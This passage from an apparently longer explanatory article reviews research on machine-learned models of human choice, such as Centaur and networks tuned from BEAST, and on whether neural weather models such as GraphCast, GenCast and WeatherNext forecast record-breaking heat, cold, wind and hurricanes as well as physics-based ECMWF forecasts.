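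The same pattern has since appeared in two-player games, where each person's payoff also depends on the other's choice. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games and trained a network that predicted choices more accurately than the leading theories.

Theory also helps less when it does not match the form of the problem. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies choices between gambles described in words instead of numbers, with 900 problems for training and validation and 100 for testing. Methods without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than theory-driven ones, even though the dataset was fairly small. The methods without theory included language models whose pre-training on text may have made up for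 the lack of task data.

### Online and laboratory participants

A large experiment may represent only the conditions in which researchers ran it. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared the online choices with the laboratory choices from the 2015 competition. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. All the networks in this table except the second were first trained to imitate BEAST.

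| Method | Error on laboratory test data | Error on online test data |
|---|---|---|
| Network tuned on laboratory data | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Network trained only on online data | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |
| Network tuned on online data | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |

Each network predicted the kind of participant it was trained on much better than the other kind. Although the online dataset was far larger, no network trained on it predicted laboratory choices as well as BEAST, which had an error of 0.0098 on the laboratory test data.

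The difference was largest when one gamble was clearly better. Online participants' choices were closer to an even split there, as if more of them were guessing or paying little attention. Thomas and colleagues therefore added a small structured model to the laboratory network. In this model, some participants guess and the rest choose as the network predicts, with extra random variation. The addition reduced the error on online data from 0.0277 to 0.0153 and accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets.

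Their result also affects how to interpret the mixture of theories. Its fixed probability of choosing a clearly better gamble improves predictions of online choices, but it may partly describe inattention on a work platform rather than how people evaluate gambles. A network trained to predict the data cannot separate inattention from evaluation unless the data or the network's structure distinguishes them.

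### One model for many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many tasks with one network, Centaur. They tuned a large language model on more than ten million human choices from experiments on memory, learning, decision-making and other topics. Nobody has to write a Bayesian model for each task, and pre-training gives Centaur background knowledge that people also use.

Centaur's critics mostly dispute what its accuracy shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour that proposes no mechanism of cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match people's answers without producing them in a human-like way, so Centaur's supporters need to defend the assumption that matching behaviour is enough. These objections matter to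 psychologists, but not to someone who only needs accurate predictions.

A third criticism also concerns prediction. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang cite a 2025 paper by Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu which suggests that Centaur may largely ignore the task and predict a participant's next response from patterns in their earlier ones, which are part of its input. For example, someone who has just pressed the left button five times may well press it again. A model that relied on such patterns would do well on familiar experiments but could fail when the task changed and the response pattern did not.

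The hybrid method mostly avoids this problem because the network first learns to do the task itself, and its input generally contains the correct answers to earlier questions instead of the participant's responses. Its training data are also fully known, whereas nobody can list everything in the training data of Centaur's underlying language model.

### Reading a tuned network

Anyone can inspect the original number-game model by listing its hypotheses and their probabilities. Tuning removes that list, so researchers have to reconstruct an approximation from the network's answers. To check their reconstruction method, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang applied it to the network that only imitated the Bayesian model, using examples generated from known rules or intervals. The method identified the correct arithmetic rule in 97.1 per cent of cases, but the exact interval in only 1.9 per cent, because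 many intervals overlap almost completely.

The reconstruction can use only hypotheses from the original model. If people follow a rule that the model doesn't include, the reconstruction will represent it as a blend of rules that the model does include. It is therefore better at showing which of the model's rules gained or lost influence than at finding new ones.

Another option is to keep the theory's form and let machine learning adjust it. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) does this with BEAST. On the largest public dataset of choices under uncertainty, the adapted version predicted about as well as deep networks, and its components still have psychological meanings.

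A network's written explanations are less dependable. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trains a language model to reason in writing before predicting choices between gambles, then collects the psychological mechanisms the model mentions. The list has dozens of entries, including near-duplicates such as "Risk-Seeking" and "Risk-seeking Behavior". It also includes "Delay Discounting", the tendency to value later rewards less, although the gambles involve no delay.

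## Forecasting weather beyond the historical record

The largest study of human choice provided about 13,000 problems as training data. Weather forecasters have decades of measurements from the whole planet and equations that describe how air moves. Neural networks now forecast ordinary weather more accurately than the best physics-based systems on many measures. Record-breaking weather is harder for them to forecast because their training data contain nothing quite like it in the same place, while the equations still apply.

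### How each forecast is made

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state at every point on a grid. Forecasters produce the analysis by combining new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. A computer then solves the equations for air movement, heat and moisture in small time steps. Approximate formulas represent processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds. This structured model is very large but has comparatively few numbers to tune.

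Small errors in the analysis grow over the course of a forecast, so weather centres run the model many times from slightly different starting points. These runs form an ensemble, and the share of runs in which an event occurs is used as the probability of that event. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run an ensemble of 50 forecasts alongside HRES, a single forecast on a finer grid.

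A learned forecast replaces the equations with a network. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe Google DeepMind's latest model, which predicts the next six hours from the previous twelve. It then treats its own prediction as input and repeats the step sixty times to cover 15 days. If Wₜ is the weather in the t-th six-hour window, then

p(W₁, …, W₆₀) = Π p(Wₜ | Wₜ₋₂, Wₜ₋₁)

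Random noise inside the network makes each run different, which gives an ensemble of 64 forecasts.

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running one version of its physics-based model over old observations. The years 1979 to 2017 provide about 57,000 six-hourly snapshots, each with about a million grid points, but only 39 Julys for any one place. WeatherNext 3 also uses ERA5 data back to 1959 and ECMWF's analyses from 2016 onwards.

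These networks therefore depend on physics-based systems for their training data, and most still start each forecast from the latest analysis produced by such a system. Any bias in that analysis carries over to the forecast, and the analysis is between six and twelve hours old by the time it can be used. WeatherNext 3 partly avoids this delay by also taking in hourly satellite images, but it still needs the analysis. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but so far most global ones are not in routine use or have coarser grids than physics-based models.

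### Errors that grow with the size of the record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. All these models are deterministic, meaning they give one forecast instead of an ensemble.

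The researchers defined a separate record for each land grid cell and calendar month. For example, a cell's July heat record is its highest July temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any higher July value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counts as a record event. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These events are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

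Across all 2020 weather, the learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), with the largest advantage in the first few days.

The learned models also forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error barely changed with the margin for cold records, and it underestimated heat and wind records much less severely. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas physical laws are not limited by past records.

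### Why a perfect forecast looks too low on record days

Learned models of this kind are trained to minimize squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If the correct forecast for a certain kind of day is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the best single forecast is 38 degrees, which is right on average over many such days.

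Now suppose that someone examines only the days that turned out hotter than 40 degrees. That threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so the average temperature on those days is

38 + 2 × φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 38 + 2 × 1.525 = 41.05

where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the share of the curve below 1. The perfect forecast appears to be 3.05 degrees too low. Raising the threshold makes it look worse.

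| Days examined | Share of all days | Average temperature | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.00 | 0 |
| Above 40 | 16% | 41.05 | −3.05 |
| Above 42 | 2.3% | 42.75 | −4.75 |
| Above 44 | 0.13% | 44.57 | −6.57 |

The apparent error grows almost linearly, even though the forecast has no ceiling. Two replies to Zhang and colleagues raised this selection effect in October 2026: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). *Beyond the record* proved that the effect applies to any distribution with outcomes on both sides of the threshold.

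The selection effect does not by itself explain why HRES did better than the networks. A single run drawn at random from the same correct distribution would also average 38 degrees on the days above 40, so it would look 3.05 degrees too low. But HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80 per cent of the records that Wessel and colleagues examined, so it did not behave like a random draw. It may have been based on better information about those days, or had more in common with the data used to check it.

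One of Zhang and colleagues' tests also makes a simple ceiling less likely. The operational version of GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, 2020. HRES still had lower errors on that year's records, even though they were in this version's training data.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Both replies avoid the selection effect by testing ensembles with proper scores. A score is proper if, on average, a forecaster gets the best result by stating the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score,

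(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability of a record is 0.16, a forecaster who always says 0.16 has an average score of 0.134. Always saying 0.5 gives 0.25. But if only record days count, the average score is (1 − p)², and the best strategy is to predict a record every day. The score has to include the days without records too.

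The continuous ranked probability score extends this idea from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and x is the actual temperature. The term 1(x ≤ z) is 0 when z is below x and 1 otherwise. If a forecast gives a single temperature, the score equals the size of the error in degrees.

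Researchers can focus the score on records by starting the integral at the old record instead of covering all temperatures. The score stays proper because they fix the starting point in advance. With a record of 40 degrees, the correct forecast in the example would score about 0.01 on a day that stayed below the record and 1.7 on a day that reached 42. A forecast that exaggerated the chance of a record would score better on the rare hot days but slightly worse on all the others.

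### Learned ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. They defined records much as Zhang and colleagues did, but with a separate record for each hour of the day as well as each grid cell and month. They also tested a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, because weather services rarely use the raw output.

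The table shows how often record temperatures exceeded every ensemble member, at lead times from half a day to five days. It also shows how much each method improved on the raw ECMWF ensemble's Brier score when forecasting records three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | – |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
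| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |

The first column counts only record days, so an ensemble can do well there by predicting too many records. Records occurred only 0.72 times as often as the corrected ensemble forecast, which helps explain why it matched the learned ensembles in the first column but not in the second. The ratio was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, which was well calibrated, and 1.48 for the raw ECMWF ensemble, which predicted far too few records. The learned ensembles, with 64 and 56 members, were also slightly larger than ECMWF's, which gave them a small advantage in the first column.

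During the heatwave of July 2022, for example, London broke its temperature record on 19 July. Twelve hours earlier, every member of the ECMWF ensemble still forecast temperatures that were too low. The learned ensembles, particularly GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

### Deeper records, cold and wind

A forecast could do well on records broken by a tenth of a degree and still fail on the most dangerous events. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured the depth of each record:

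depth = (new value − old record)/s

where s measures how much that month's most extreme value usually varies from year to year at that place. If the hottest July temperature typically varies by 1.5 degrees, a depth of 2 means 3 degrees above the old record.

A test on the weather of 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021 and a coarser grid, compared WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble. Two days ahead, all four learned ensembles had better record scores than ECMWF's, by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent for heat and between 9 and 17 per cent for cold.

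For heat, the advantage grew with depth. At a depth of 2, the learned ensembles' scores were 55 to 62 per cent better two days ahead. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 28 heat records in the whole dataset were that deep, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from days without such a record, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted these deep records about eight times as often as they occurred. On the 28 record cases, WeatherNext 2's temperature forecasts were 18 per cent worse than ECMWF's by the ordinary CRPS.

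Results for wind were less favourable. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles improved on ECMWF's record scores by 16 to 19 per cent, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat ECMWF on both record scores.

### The data used to check the forecasts

Nobody measures the temperature at every grid point, so researchers check forecasts against an estimate such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The two often show different records. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. ERA5 has a coarser grid, which smooths out some of the differences between mountains and valleys.

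In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of checking the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every model against both. The table shows the typical error of forecasts made two days ahead for the 2020 records identified in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, checked against ERA5 | Heat, checked against ECMWF analysis | Wind, checked against ERA5 | Wind, checked against ECMWF analysis |
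|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, each kind of model appears more accurate when checked against the data it is most closely related to. If HRES is checked against ECMWF's analysis and GraphCast against ERA5, as in the original study, HRES appears to win by 0.87 to 1.42. Zhang and colleagues also checked every model against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES won again, but the table suggests that this choice favours HRES. The wind results are more robust and are the best remaining support for the original conclusion, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever data the researchers used.

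The learned ensembles' advantage also depends partly on the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, ECMWF's ensemble had better Brier scores for records three days ahead than either learned ensemble. WeatherNext 2 and this version of GenCast had been adjusted to the operational analysis. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5 but not against the operational analysis.

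Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a more neutral check, because neither learned ensemble trained on them directly. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 per cent better than ECMWF's at three days ahead and 19 per cent better at three and a half days. About half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ECMWF's. But all the ensembles were much worse at predicting local peaks than the gridded data had suggested.

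The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Zhang and colleagues drew. The older, deterministic models in their study understated records, especially for wind, but that does not show that neural networks in general cannot forecast beyond past records. The newer neural ensembles usually forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble does. Too few heat records have been broken by a very wide margin to tell whether the same is true of those.

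### Removing the strongest storms from training

A local record may still fall within the range of a network's training data if that data covers the whole planet. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid, and the network can apply what it learned in one place to another. A stricter test of extrapolation is to remove every example of one kind of event from the training data.

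In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained two versions of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model. One used all the data from 1979 to 2015, and the other used the same data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. Both versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second had not learned to extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones and could not accurately forecast category 5 storms.

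Other versions trained on data that excluded strong storms from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. These had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This experiment is better evidence of a limit than the study of records, because the versions had the same design and were tested on the same storms. The selection effect applied to all of them, so the differences in their forecasts must have come from the training data.

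A second problem is that ERA5 itself makes the winds of strong storms too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. In about 90 per cent of cases from 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the places where the storm actually went. But the peak winds in both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast were too weak. Although both models were trained further on ECMWF's analyses, which contain stronger winds, the intensity of their storms remained closer to ERA5's.

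The learned models still captured the relationship between wind and pressure in real storms, where stronger winds go with lower central pressure. Although WeatherNext 2's training objective scores each variable separately, its rank correlation between the two was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that developers could try to correct the intensity without losing this relationship.

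### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind addressed the weak winds by training its WeatherNext Cyclones model on expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms, including their observed wind speeds, as well as on global weather. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of track and intensity are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its grid cells are 28 km wide, although meteorologists had thought that accurate intensity forecasts needed a much finer grid. The developers do not fully understand why the model works so well.

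The company increased the ensemble from 50 forecasts per storm in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 to catch rare events, such as a storm that strengthens very quickly. An outcome with a 1 per cent chance would be missing from 50 independent forecasts about 60 per cent of the time, but almost never from 1,000.

The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in its forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the center's *Forecast Verification Report* that its official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 beat every model except Google DeepMind's, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. DeepMind's model also did very well in the eastern Pacific at two to five days. Intensity was harder to predict in the Atlantic, where many storms strengthened rapidly, and human forecasters predicted those episodes better than the models did.

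The lead of Google DeepMind's model grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones. The two were about equal on intensity, where a corrected average of several models did best. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

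The forecasters in these comparisons had access to the model's output, because the center uses it. They also avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, since people plan evacuations around the forecasts. Lowry notes that they knowingly give up some accuracy for this consistency. For Hurricane Lowell in 2026, Google DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions changed far more from one to the next.

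Other learned models have not done as well. ECMWF's learned model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than using historical averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that reduced the intensity error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms. So far the correction covers only the single forecast, not the ensemble.

### Combining physics and learning

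The simplest hybrid keeps the physics-based forecast and learns to correct it. The corrected ensemble in Wessel and colleagues' study works this way. If m is the average of ECMWF's ensemble and s² its variance, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + bm + a seasonal adjustment

variance = γ + δs²

The correction has six coefficients for each grid cell and lead time, including two for the seasonal adjustment. The researchers fitted them to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Three days ahead, the correction improved ECMWF's overall temperature score by 14 per cent, while WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better than uncorrected ECMWF. More than half of the gap came from regular errors that a very simple correction could remove. The correction also improved the Brier score for records by 14 per cent, even though its normal distribution gave records too much probability.

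The corrected average that did best on hurricane intensity applies a similar idea to several models at once. It weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its usual bias.

Another kind of hybrid puts the network inside the physics-based model. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a network for smaller processes such as clouds. Zhang and colleagues hope that such models will combine the speed of networks with the ability of physical laws to extrapolate. It is too early to say whether they achieve this for records at ground level. NeuralGCM doesn't output the temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues could test it only on temperatures higher in the atmosphere.

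Physics can also supply extra training data. Zhang and colleagues propose using climate models to simulate plausible extremes that have never happened, and adding them to a network's training set. The storm-removal experiment suggests this could help if the simulated storms are realistic. As with TabPFN, the quality of the network's predictions would then depend on the quality of the simulator.

### Rain, rarer events and a warmer climate

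The studies of records cover only temperature and wind. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. In Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Kyle Hilburn calls extreme rain an important gap, since it is hard to model and to observe. In one case, however, GraphCast predicted unprecedented rain well, in Dubai in 2024, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

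The two October studies each tested their ensembles on a single year, 2022. They scored conditions at fixed times 12 hours apart, so they did not measure wind gusts or how long a heatwave lasted. Van Velthoven and colleagues also used grid cells well over 100 km wide, which smooth out local peaks.

A much warmer climate would be a far more severe distribution shift than any of these tests. The test years came soon after the models' training data ended, and developers can keep closing that gap by retraining. For example, the version of WeatherNext 3 now in use was trained on data up to June 2026. A network simulating the weather of a world several degrees warmer could not be updated this way. Physical laws would still apply in that world, but the approximate formulas that physics-based models use for clouds and other small-scale processes might not, so their results would be somewhat uncertain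 too.

Wessel and colleagues propose testing whether learned models correctly forecast extremes simulated by climate models. Climate models can generate large numbers of these extremes, including some beyond anything on record, so researchers would not have to wait for such weather to occur.
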